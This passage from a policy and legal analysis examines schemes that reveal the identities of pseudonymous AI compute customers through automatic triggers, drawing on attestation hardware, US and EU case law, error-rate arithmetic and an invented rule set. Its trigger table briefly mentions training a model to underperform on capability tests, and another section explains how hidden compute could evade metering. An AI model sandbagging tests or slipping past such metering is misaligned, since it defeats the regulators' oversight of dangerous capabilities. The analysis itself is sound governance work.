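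Apple put the plan on hold after a month, told *Wired* in December 2022 that it had dropped it, and explained why the following year. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts this, and Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* contains Apple's full letter of explanation. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's photos would create new openings for data thieves, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had turned the tool against political or religious activity. It also mentioned innocent parents whom other companies' scanners had flagged over pictures of their babies. The worry that a tool will be turned on new targets applies less to a compute budget, because it counts operations and has no list of targets to extend.

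### When the count is wrong

The mathematics guarantees that eleven tokens reveal a customer, but using 10²⁵ FLOP will reveal one only if the provider demands the right number of tokens. The table shows four invented customers.

| What the customer does | Tokens handed over | Does the regulator learn its name? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the first attempt | 9 | No |
| Loses a run after 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ | 11 | Yes |
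| Runs eleven experiments of 10²³ FLOP, each on a new token | 11 | Yes |
| Trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a provider that skips every other token | 10 | No |

The third customer has used barely a tenth of its budget. A scheme could prevent this by letting several jobs share a token or by issuing smaller ones. The fourth case is harder to prevent, because the provider may not want to lose the customer's business.

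An honest provider can also be wrong, for example about the number format. Apple's threshold reduced errors because false matches on different photos were usually independent. But a meter that overcounts by a factor of two does so for every token, so waiting for eleven tokens doesn't help.

The second customer could ask for a refund. Crapis and Buterin's scheme and Slamanig's scheme both let customers recover allowance they reserved but didn't use. With a polynomial, the regulator can't forget a point it has seen, but the provider could accept the same token again for the replacement run, because the regulator learns nothing new from seeing the same point twice. Somebody would still have to confirm that the first run had failed, and a provider with the power to grant refunds could use that power to keep a favoured customer anonymous.

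Once the regulator has eleven points, neither a refund nor an appeal can hide the name again. The provider could hold the eleventh token for 15 days to give the customer time to object, but then somebody would again have the power to withhold the name. Camenisch and colleagues developed a more lenient version for sensors that accidentally repeat a report after a reset. The system detects every repeat but can calculate the sensor's identity only after a set number of them. Allowing two spare compute tokens would work less well, because customers would plan to use them, which would in effect raise the threshold to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

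The customer does get a warning, because it can count its own tokens and has to hand over the eleventh itself. It can stop at ten if it cares enough about its anonymity, or complain before going on if it disputes the provider's count.

### Events that the tokens can't count

*BLAC*, by Tsang, Au and colleagues, explains why this method doesn't extend to most kinds of misconduct. It works if the offence is doing something too many times, such as spending a coin twice, but it can't identify someone for defacing a web page, because a person has to judge whether an edit is vandalism. Crapis and Buterin faced the same problem with customers who ask an AI model for help building a weapon. They added a second deposit that the provider can destroy while the customer stays anonymous. The provider can't keep the deposit, so it gains nothing from a false accusation.

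The other triggers have the same difficulty. A model's failure in a safety test or an attack on a network doesn't produce another point on the customer's polynomial. A scheme could give the tester a missing point to send when certifying that a model has failed. The regulator would then need the tester's point to calculate the name, but the tester could send it without a failed test. For a list match, software can compare the entries, as Apple's would have, but someone has to certify that the registration number and owners the customer entered are real.

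For cases that need judgement, Tsang and colleagues let a service block a user without learning who the user is. A regulator could similarly tell compute providers to stop serving a pseudonym until the customer comes forward. The regulator could lift a mistaken suspension, but the customer would still have lost time and money. Suspension is a weaker threat once training is over, because the customer may already have its model and no longer need the chips.

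### What the chip could confirm

A chip could take over some of the attester's work through hardware attestation, which produces a signed report of the software the chip has loaded. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the hardware records a hash of each program as the machine starts, then signs the record with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The software runs in protected memory that the data center's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. AMD and Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 offer this, and some providers already sell it as part of their confidential computing services.

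A scheme could use attestation to show that a particular program was running to count operations and stop work when the tokens ran out. The regulator would then depend less on the provider's honesty. Attestation could also confirm that a named capability test ran on a model with a particular hash and produced a particular score. It couldn't show that the test measured the right danger or that the score reflected the model's full capability.

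However, present systems have a large gap. The report covers only one virtual machine, a self-contained software environment, and the operator could start a second one on the same hardware without the meter. Gloria Z calculates that in a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, hiding 1 percent of the compute would let a customer reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days and avoid handing over one token. Reaching 10²⁵ at that rate would take more than three years. If the operator could hide 10 percent, the customer could use the compute covered by a whole ten-token budget in less than four months without being detected. Measurements of electricity and network traffic might reveal the hidden compute, but nobody has settled on a way to account for all the compute in a data center.

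The reports also depend on the manufacturers keeping their signing keys secret, because anyone who obtained the keys could produce a valid report for software that wasn't running. A Chinese customer might be reluctant to rely on keys held by AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which are all American. The owner of a data center can also attack the hardware physically, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory. Even without such an attack, an operator may be able to change what a program does through settings that the report leaves out.

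Gloria Z thinks engineers can fix most of the security flaws, and is more worried that outsiders can't inspect how companies design and make the chips. Many of these concerns are about governments cheating on a treaty, and a commercial provider would have less to gain from forging a report. But an operator could start an unmetered machine without breaking any cryptography. For now, a token scheme would do better to take its count from the provider's billing records and have an auditor compare them with the chips' reports.

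## Does the law allow identity to be revealed when no one judges the case?

No court has ruled on a scheme that automatically releases compute customers' names, but judges have dealt with similar questions about bank reports and illegal downloads. In the United States, a government could probably obtain a customer's name and compute total without a judge's approval. European law also lets an authority identify somebody without a judge in many cases, but a person must review the case first if identification could expose details of someone's private life.

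### What an American provider can hand over

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to keep private, and it usually needs a warrant from a judge to do so. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) examines how this applies to companies that rent out chips.

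Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the phone numbers a person dialled were unprotected, because the phone company already recorded them for its own purposes. Lu expects courts to treat a customer's payment details and compute usage the same way. Encrypted training data is different, because the provider can't read it and the customer has taken steps to keep it secret.

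The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required a warrant for records of where a mobile phone had been. Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes the doctrine, concedes in *The Supreme Court's last best chance to stop the surveillance state* that the decision was deliberately narrow. *Carpenter* would probably not help a company that rents 10,000 chips, because renting them is a deliberate purchase and the invoices reveal far less than a record of somebody's movements.

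A provider can also become the government's agent, in which case its own inspections count as searches. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, which American companies must report if they find them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because no law had forced it to look for the images. Similarly, counting compute should not make a provider an agent, because providers already count chip-hours to bill customers. A law that made them inspect training data would be riskier. As far as is publicly known, they don't do this now, and they have promised customers that they won't.

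Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open material that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. Two appeals courts have held that they do. Two others allowed officials to open it without a warrant, in one case because the court considered the software reliable enough. A trigger that releases only a name and a compute total avoids this dispute. If the alarm also let the regulator open the customer's training data, a court might require a warrant.

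The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the government can make a company report. Courts generally allow such a requirement if the information is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial, and disclosing it isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks that a customer's name and the time and size of a training run would meet this standard. A provider's view on whether a model could help with cyberattacks might not, because it would be an opinion about something the provider can't see. This is another reason to have an approved tester, rather than the provider, certify a dangerous capability.

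Lu also argues that the government couldn't make providers write software to break their own encryption, because some courts treat code as speech and providers would be undermining their public promises about privacy. The question arose in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by another method before the courts settled the question.

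### Bank reports and a promise of anonymity

The closest American precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), which upheld the cash reports described earlier. A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union had challenged the law. A lower court struck down the domestic reports because the law could have allowed the Treasury to demand details of almost any transaction. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, considering only what the Treasury had actually demanded.

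In the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, the Court found that the reports covered abnormally large cash transactions and that the bank already had much of the information. It held that the demand didn't violate the bank's rights because it was limited and relevant to the government's purpose. This reasoning suits a compute trigger with a published threshold. The bank had to send in depositors' names without anyone first deciding they were suspicious, and the majority didn't object.

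However, the Court never decided whether the reports violated the rights of the bank's customers, because none of the depositors had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000. They therefore had no standing, meaning they couldn't show the rule affected them. The Court added that it wasn't implying such a claim would succeed. It also left open whether customers had a right to know that the bank was reporting them. Both questions would matter to a compute customer.

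Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed with the result but warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. If both had dissented, the banks would have won five to four. Financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs, and Powell worried about leaving access to "unreviewed executive discretion". An automatic trigger would answer part of that concern by removing the discretion, but it wouldn't provide the neutral judge Powell wanted.

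Nobody had promised the bank's customers anonymity in 1974, but such a promise might not have given them a constitutional right anyway. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for their bank records, even if they had given the bank the information in confidence. A compute customer would therefore depend mainly on the law that set up the scheme for protection. A regulator that obtained a customer's name without a trigger would be breaking that law, but Congress could change the law.

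Customers who had relied on the old promise might then ask for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might have to pay a pesticide maker for disclosing trade secrets it had guaranteed to keep confidential. The fact that a company is training a very large model might be a trade secret, even though the company's name isn't. The claim would be weaker if only one government office learned of the training.

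The provider's contract could reduce the uncertainty by listing every trigger and who would receive the name. Lu explains that courts disagree about whether people who accept a company's terms of service have agreed to a search. One judge found that users had agreed when the terms made clear that the company would actively help law enforcement, but not when the terms mentioned this only in passing.

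Some groups would have a better claim to anonymity than an ordinary company. In *Shultz*, the ACLU argued that its bank records could expose its members. The Court considered this claim premature because the government hadn't asked for the records, but it has recognised in other cases that forcing an organisation to disclose its membership can violate the First Amendment. Contributors to a community training run might make a similar argument, especially if the group had a political purpose.

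A year after *Shultz*, in *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975, also on FindLaw), the Court let the tax authority demand a Kentucky bank's records without naming a suspect. The authority wanted to identify whoever had deposited $40,000 in badly decayed $100 bills there. Congress responded in 1976 by requiring a judge's approval for such demands. American law is therefore stricter about an official who singles out an unknown customer than about a rule requiring banks to report every customer whose transaction exceeds a fixed amount.

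### France's three warnings

In France, an internet address can work much like a pseudonym. Organisations that represent copyright owners collect the addresses of people who appear to be sharing films or music illegally. A public authority then asks the internet provider for the name behind each address. Hadopi did this until 2022, when a new regulator, Arcom, took over.

1. After the first report, the authority sends the subscriber a warning.
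2. If there is another within six months, it can send a second warning.
3. If there is another within a year of that, it tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible and may refer the case to a prosecutor. The fine for failing to secure a connection is up to €1,500, or €3,000 for a repeat offence.

Hadopi sent 827,791 warnings in 2019. Its staff relied mainly on software, which checked that each report was complete but didn't assess the facts. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and three other organisations asked a French court to strike down the decree behind the system. The court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where all the judges heard it together. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) explains that the full court sits only in rare cases of exceptional importance.

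In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the Court allowed the system on certain conditions. Internet providers must store names, addresses and other data separately, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. The authority may use the data only to identify suspects and take action against them. It may also need somebody else's approval before identifying a person, depending on how much the identification could reveal.

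| What the authority does | Must a court or independent body review it first? |
|---|---|
| Learns who was using an address, without linking the name to any communication | No, in principle |
| Links a person's name to the title of a shared work for the first or second time | No, if the other conditions are met |
| Links the same person's name to a title for the third time | Yes |
| Obtains data that could allow precise conclusions about someone's private life | Yes |
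| Obtains such data in a justified emergency | No, but the review must follow quickly |

The third link matters because several film titles together might reveal a subscriber's religion, politics, health or sexual orientation, even if a single title reveals little.

The French government argued that software could carry out any review, since it would only need to check that the reports were complete. The Court of Justice rejected this, holding that a human being has to balance the needs of the investigation against the person's rights, so software can check some of the facts but can't do the whole review. The Court also wanted human checks alongside the automated processing of the earlier reports, though it didn't require anyone to approve each identification in advance.

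La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) condemned the judgment for allowing mass, automated identification over petty offences. But Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* reports that France's highest administrative court applied the judgment's conditions on 30 April 2026 and found the French system unlawful. The decree didn't ensure that providers stored the data separately, and it let Arcom make the third link without approval. The court ordered the government to revise the decree. Until then, Arcom may link names to titles only to send the first two warnings.

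The judgment interprets a directive on electronic communications, which may not cover the rental of chips. If a court applied the same reasoning, a trigger that gave a regulator only a company's name would resemble the first warning, and nobody would have to approve it beforehand. The name reveals more when its owner has long used one pseudonym, because the regulator can connect it to every earlier run. A company's runs mostly reveal commercial information, but an independent researcher's might reveal work on a particular illness or for a political campaign.

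A drafter could deal with this by having one office receive an individual customer's name and another keep the records of past runs. The name would still be revealed automatically, and an independent reviewer would have to approve only the more intrusive step of linking it to those records.

### Why Article 22 does little for companies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Releasing a name to one office might not be serious enough for Article 22 to apply. A customer would have a better argument if the release automatically started an investigation or suspended the customer's account.

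*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, and a law that authorises it. Even then, the person must have suitable safeguards, which may include the right to have a human step in. The law that set up an unmasking scheme could therefore also authorise automatic release, as long as it included such safeguards.

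A "data subject" is a human being, so a company such as Mistral couldn't use Article 22 to keep its corporate name from a regulator. Its directors and owners might be able to invoke the article, because the identity file could contain their dates of birth and home addresses. The rule could avoid most of this problem by releasing only the company's name at first. An individual who rents chips in their own name would have the article's full protection.

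The GDPR might not apply if the regulator were investigating crimes. The Court of Justice held that Hadopi's work fell under a separate directive on criminal law enforcement. That directive gives people the right to see, correct and erase their data, complain to an independent authority and go to court. Article 22 no longer applies in Britain, which has replaced it with new provisions, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

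### Must somebody look first?

The argument for reviewing every release has four premises:

1. A regulator can't unlearn a name.
2. Any fixed rule will sometimes release a name by mistake.
3. If nobody can undo a mistake, somebody must prevent it.
4. Only a person who examines the case can recognise the mistake.

If all four are true, a person must examine each case before the identity holder releases the name.

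Rules can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the event that triggers the rule never happened, for example because a provider assumed the wrong number format and doubled its figure for the customer's compute. A reviewer can find that error in the provider's logs without judging the customer. In other cases the event did happen, but the customer is harmless, like the meteorological institute with its huge weather model. To spare the institute, the reviewer would have to decide that its model was safe.

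The argument is a good reason to check the facts before every release. It also justifies judging the customer only if a correct but unnecessary release would do enough harm. Publishing the institute's name might harm the institute, but giving the name to one office with a duty of secrecy would probably do little harm. American law already allows a similar harm, since banks report many honest people who handle large amounts of cash.

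Defenders of automatic triggers can also reply that reviewers make mistakes and abuse their power. An official who can approve a release on general grounds can do so to help a competitor or please a minister. Such abuse is hard to detect, because every case is a little different and the official can always give a reason.

A regulator can test a published rule before it exposes anyone, by applying the proposed threshold to a year of pseudonymous reports and counting the customers it would have unmasked. Suppose there were 40, and 30 of them could show an auditor that they had trained only weather models or video generators. The drafter could then change the rule while all 40 were still anonymous. This trial wouldn't show how customers might behave once the rule was in force, but nobody can test an official's future discretion even to this extent.

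Testing the rule in court would be harder. In the United States, a customer might have to show that the trigger was likely to affect it. The depositors in *Shultz* failed to show this for cash reports. A customer that sued in its own name would also reveal the identity it was trying to keep secret. American courts sometimes allow pseudonyms, but they usually expect a good reason, and a company's commercial interests may not be enough.

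One compromise would let an independent reviewer block the release of an identity but never order it. The reviewer couldn't expose a customer on a hunch but could still protect a favoured one. The trigger would no longer be fully automatic, because its effect would depend on the reviewer's view of the customer.

### Safeguards before and after the release

Some safeguards leave the trigger automatic, in the sense that nobody considers whether this particular customer deserves to lose its anonymity.

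| Safeguard | Can it prevent a mistaken release? | Is the trigger still automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the customer | Only if the customer has time to respond | Yes |
| A short delay for objections about whether the event happened | Yes | Yes |
| A right to argue that the customer is harmless | Yes | No |
| Review by a court or independent body that weighs both sides' interests | Yes | No |
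| Compensation | No, but it gives whoever pays a reason to be careful | Yes |
| Regular independent audits | Not the first time, but they can prevent repeats | Yes |

Notice and a short delay work best together. During the 15 days in the earlier example, a customer could object that the provider had counted the same chips twice, or that the "Huaxin" on a sanctions list was a different company. The provider or identity holder would pass the evidence to an independent reviewer under the customer's pseudonym, and the name would stay secret until the reviewer decided. A fixed deadline for that decision would discourage customers from objecting only to gain time.

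The EU's AI Act goes further by letting a developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then decides. The meteorological institute would welcome the same right under an unmasking rule, but an official would have to judge its case. It might also have to reveal so much about its model that the official could guess the institute's name.

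Warning a customer before releasing its name can be dangerous after an incident, because the customer could delete evidence or move its model elsewhere. In such cases, the rule could release the name at once and have a reviewer check the facts within a few days, much as the Court of Justice allows in emergencies. If the reviewer found a mistake, the regulator would have to delete the name and could not use it as grounds for an investigation, though its staff would still remember it.

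Compensation is hard to calculate when only one office has learned the name, because the customer may not be able to prove a loss. A fixed payment for each mistaken release would remove the need to prove one. But if the provider had to pay, it could protect itself by reporting slightly less compute than customers had used, so the scheme would also need a penalty for underreporting.

The Court of Justice required regular audits of the French system by a body independent of the authority, partly because automated processing produces false positives. The auditor must check how well the system protects personal data and how reliably it detects offences. In a compute scheme, an auditor could recalculate the totals for a sample of customers, including some just below the threshold, to find customers who were identified by mistake and customers who should have been identified but weren't.

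## How should the triggers be combined?

Each of the four triggers has a different weakness.

| Trigger | Who can attest to it | When it can fire | How a customer can avoid it | Which harmless customers it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The compute provider, with an auditor checking its records | During training | Split the run, use a provider outside the scheme, or start from somebody else's model | Anyone who trains at a large scale, such as a weather institute |
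| Capability finding | An outside tester | Mostly after training | Refuse the test, or train the model to underperform | Security companies, vaccine laboratories, and users of capable open-weight models |
| List match | The identity holder | Before training, and whenever the list or the owners change | Set up a new subsidiary, or hide the owner | Companies with similar names, and harmless subsidiaries |
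| Incident | An investigator, usually with the customer's help | After the harm | Say nothing | Victims of theft or of a faked incident |

A drafter could try to make up for these weaknesses by combining several triggers. Releasing a name when any one trigger fires will identify more of the dangerous customers, while requiring two to fire will expose fewer harmless ones. How much the results differ depends largely on how rare dangerous customers are.

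### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a scheme covers 2,000 pseudonymous customers, and ten of them give real cause for concern. A trigger catches 90 percent of those ten and wrongly fires on 5 percent of the other 1,990:

correct releases = 0.90 × 10 = 9

wrong releases = 0.05 × 1,990 = 99.5

The trigger sounds accurate, but only about one in twelve of the names it releases belongs to a customer of concern.

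Suppose we add a second trigger of the same quality, and the two are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If the rule requires both, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 customers of concern and wrongly names 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,990 = 5 others. If either is enough, the rule misses a customer only when both triggers do. It then catches 9.9 of the ten but also names 194 harmless customers. The table adds two more ways to combine triggers of this quality.

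| Rule | Correct releases | Customers missed | Wrong releases | Share of released names that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 8% |
| Both of two | 8.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 62% |
| Either of two | 9.9 | 0.1 | 194.0 | 5% |
| At least two of three | 9.7 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 40% |
| Any one of four | 10.0 | 0.0 | 369.1 | 3% |

If a drafter writes four separate triggers into a law without considering how they combine, the law exposes almost a fifth of the harmless customers, as the last row shows. Requiring two of three triggers works much better, because an error in one trigger isn't enough to release a name wrongly or to block a release that should happen.

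### Why real triggers do worse

The rates in this example are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the triggers are independent. If a harmless customer that set off one trigger had a 50 percent chance of setting off the other, instead of 5 percent, requiring both would produce about 50 wrong releases instead of five.

Overlap of this kind is likely. Erben and colleagues see compute's link to a developer's financial resources as an advantage of compute thresholds, because regulation then falls on the companies most able to bear it. But wealth also affects the other triggers. A large, ordinary developer trains big models, which tend to score highly in capability tests. It may own dozens of subsidiaries, any of which could have a name similar to one on a sanctions list, and it has enough users for something to go wrong eventually.

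Triggers also overlap when they rely on the same records. If the identity holder mistakenly puts two unrelated companies under one pseudonym, their combined compute may pass the threshold, and both will appear to match a list that names only one of them. A single clerical error can therefore set off both triggers, which then seem to confirm each other.

A rule that requires both a compute threshold and a capability finding may miss too many dangerous customers. Suppose five of the ten are adapting downloaded models and use hardly any compute. The rule can then catch at most the other five, however good the capability test is. Customers can also evade the rule by avoiding just one of the triggers, and they will choose whichever is easier to avoid.

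Two triggers work best together when they rely on different facts and are attested by different parties. The American remote-access rule for chips already combines two such conditions, the amount of computing power and the location of a company's headquarters. A provider's error in counting its chips doesn't affect where the customer is based. But this pair is useful only to a regulator interested in large customers from particular countries, and it would miss a dangerous domestic developer.

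### Weighing a wrong name against a missed one

To choose between the rules, a drafter has to decide how much worse it is to miss a customer of concern than to name a harmless one. If missing one is *r* times as bad, the total harm is:

harm = wrong releases + *r* × customers missed

This comes to 99.5 + *r* for one trigger, about 5 + 1.9*r* if the rule requires both of two, and about 194 + 0.1*r* if either of two is enough. All three are equal when *r* is about 105. Requiring both does the least harm of the three when *r* is lower than that, and accepting either does the least when *r* is higher. A single trigger is therefore never the best choice if a second one of the same quality is available. Of the five rules in the table, requiring two of three does the least harm when *r* is between about 6 and 1,000.

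Putting a value on *r* is harder. Most customers of concern will never cause a disaster, and the regulator might not prevent one even if it knew the customer's name. Suppose a customer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and knowing its name would give the regulator a 20 percent chance of preventing it. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, missing the customer costs $2 million on average. If a wrong release costs $10 million, the value that the customer in the earlier examples put on its anonymity, then *r* is 0.2 and the rule should require both triggers. For a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, with the same probabilities, *r* is 200 and requiring two of three triggers would be better.

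The $10 million figure is probably too high if the name goes to only one office, which must keep it secret. At $100,000, the same two disasters give values of 20 and 20,000, and the second is high enough to justify releasing names on any one of four triggers. These figures are guesses. If the regulator has no staff to follow up a name, it has almost no chance of preventing a disaster, and even a few wrong releases are hard to justify.

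The formula also treats each wrong release as a separate harm. If a scheme names a hundred harmless customers a year, others may move to providers outside it or buy their own chips, and the regulator will lose sight of their training runs altogether.

### Designs between a rule and an official

Revealing the customer in stages would reduce the harm from mistakes. A single trigger could release only the customer's country and type of organisation, and a second could release the name. With two independent triggers of the quality assumed above, about 204 customers would set off at least one, but only 13 would set off both and have their names revealed. For the other 191, the regulator would learn only that the customer was, for example, a Canadian university or a Japanese manufacturer. It could then pass the case to the authorities in that country, or ask questions suited to that type of organisation.

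The first stage can reveal more than the drafter intends. If 2,000 customers come from 40 countries and fall into five types of organisation, there are 200 groups with an average of ten customers each. But many groups will be much smaller, and the regulator also knows the size of the customer's run. "A French start-up that has trained above 10²⁵ FLOP" is very likely to be Mistral. The rule could therefore require that a description fit at least ten customers with runs of similar size before anyone releases it. If it fits fewer, the regulator would get a broader description, such as "a European company", which would be less useful to it.

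Staging also needs a firm rule for what triggers the second stage. If an official can ask for the name after seeing that the customer is Chinese, the first stage only gives the official a reason to use discretion.

A second design releases names automatically only on exact facts, which are those that two competent clerks would always record the same way. A missed deadline is an exact fact, and so is a registration number identical to one on a list, but whether an event is a "serious incident" is open to dispute. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the EU's law required OpenAI to report the July hack of Hugging Face, but that it may not cover future incidents. The same hack arguably didn't count under the American state laws discussed earlier. In this design, an uncertain event would only lead somebody to ask the customer questions under its pseudonym.

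The customer could ignore those questions, so the third element of the design is a deadline. If no answer arrives by then, the identity holder releases the customer's name, as it does when a customer refuses a capability test.

Most harmless customers can answer questions easily, so a larger share of those who stay silent should be customers the regulator is looking for. Suppose the single trigger above leads to questions instead of releasing names. If 95 percent of the harmless customers it flags answer satisfactorily, and a third of the dangerous ones invent a convincing answer, the scheme releases six correct names and five wrong ones. That is slightly worse than requiring two independent triggers, but it needs only one trigger.

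The weak point is the word "satisfactorily", because somebody has to use discretion to judge the reply. If any reply counted, a customer could send a page of nonsense. A drafter can instead ask for specific documents, such as training logs or a tester's certificate, and have an auditor confirm that they arrived and are genuine. This works for questions that documents can settle, such as whether five jobs produced five models, but not for a question like "What do you intend to do with this model?"

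### A presumption that the customer can rebut

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold differently. Under Article 51, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to overturn that presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details.

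1. When it notifies the Commission, the developer can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception.
2. The developer has to prove its case. The Commission expects actual or predicted test scores, and strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, number of parameters and training methods. Safety measures don't count as a reason to exempt a model, because the developer of a risky model has to take them anyway.
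3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must show the developer a draft of its decision and let it respond. The developer has to meet all its duties while it waits, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.
4. If the Commission accepts, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or turn out to be wrong.
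5. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.
6. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk, but has to protect trade secrets.

This procedure may also cover models that a company keeps to itself. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes such models.

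As of early December 2026, no public record shows that a developer has tried to overturn the presumption. One reason may be that developers don't have to comply yet for many of the older models, where the case for an exemption is strongest. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

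There is evidence from another EU law with almost the same wording. The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online services. It presumes that a company is one if it passes certain thresholds, for example a market value of €75 billion and a large number of European users. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* describes three outcomes for companies that contested this:

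- The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser at once, in 2023.
- It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without a full investigation. ByteDance had argued, among other things, that most of its market value came from its business in China.
- It investigated Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (Bing, Edge and its advertising business), and designated none of them.

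A company with a reasonable case can therefore succeed, but the standard is high. The EU's General Court held in ByteDance's case that a company's arguments must call the presumption into question with a "high degree of plausibility". ByteDance appealed, and on 15 October 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice endorsed the same standard and proposed dismissing the appeal, as Schrepel explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026). The Court doesn't have to follow that advice.

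An unmasking rule would have to change this arrangement in at least two ways. Under the AI Act, a developer complies first and argues later, which is acceptable because the Commission can lift a duty. A regulator can't undo the disclosure of a name, so the customer would have to stay anonymous while somebody considered its arguments. Every customer would then have a reason to argue, if only to delay being identified. The Commission had 45 working days to decide on ByteDance, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the iMessage case ended only on 12 February 2024, more than five months after the investigation began, and most training runs would be over in that time.

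The other problem is that the evidence can include details of the model that reveal whose it is. The customer would therefore have to present its argument to an independent reviewer with a duty of secrecy, who would still be judging the individual case.

A fixed exemption takes less work where the harmless customers have something simple in common. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a weather-prediction model that, despite its 10²⁴ FLOP, isn't a general-purpose model because it can't generate language or turn text into images or video. Under such an exemption, the meteorological institute wouldn't have to argue about systemic risk. A tester could confirm in an afternoon that its model produces only weather maps.

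### A specimen rule set

The following rules are an invented illustration of how these designs could fit together. The numbers in them are arbitrary.

1. An independent registry acts as identity holder. It gives a single pseudonym to all companies in which the same ultimate owner holds at least half the shares.
2. Providers report, under its pseudonym, any customer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training in 12 months, and they send the registry a running total.
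3. If a customer's total passes 10²⁶ FLOP, an auditor asks for records of all its projects. If the customer doesn't show within 30 days that each was a separate model below 10²⁶, the registry releases its name.
4. A customer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must give an assigned tester everything on a published list within 60 days of finishing. If it doesn't, the registry releases its name. If the model fails the test, the registry releases only the customer's country and type of organisation, and the regulator asks for specified documents through the provider. The name follows if they don't arrive within 14 days.
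5. The registry releases the name if the registration number of the customer, or of a company that holds at least half its shares, is identical to one on an agreed public list.
6. The registry releases the name if an attack or accident kills someone, puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours or destroys property worth more than $10 million, and the provider's records trace it to the customer's machines. Customers report thefts and all other incidents under their pseudonyms.
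7. Before a release under rules 3 to 5, the customer has 15 days to object that the event didn't happen, and an independent reviewer has another 15 to decide. Under rule 6, the registry releases the name at once and the reviewer checks the facts within three days.
8. The regulator can't obtain a name in any other way without a court order.

The first test case is an association of 15 universities that rents chips through a single account. Each university trains its own model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so none has to take a capability test. Together they use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the auditor asks for records. Thirteen universities send theirs in time and two don't. Under rule 3, the association loses its anonymity, even though the missing records cover only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

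The drafter could fix this by requiring only enough records to bring the unexplained compute below 10²⁶ FLOP. Records from three universities would then be enough. But this would also make cheating easier, because a developer that had secretly used the whole 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one model would have to forge records for about a sixth of it instead of all of it.

The second customer is a start-up that trains one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No single provider has enough free chips, so the start-up splits the training across three, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. Because the start-up has one pseudonym, the registry adds the three amounts. The start-up can't show that it trained separate models, so the registry releases its name, as the drafter intended. But if one provider is in a country outside the scheme, the registry counts only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the name stays secret.

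The start-up still has to submit its model for testing, and the tester could use the model to check the total. Suppose it has 700 billion parameters and was trained on 28.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the providers reported. The tester can count the parameters in the file but has to ask the customer for the number of tokens. If the start-up claims 19 trillion, the result is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which appears to match the providers' reports. This check would make every customer disclose a figure that many regard as a trade secret, and it would mainly catch those who answered honestly. Bringing the third country into the scheme would be a better fix, but it could take years of negotiation.

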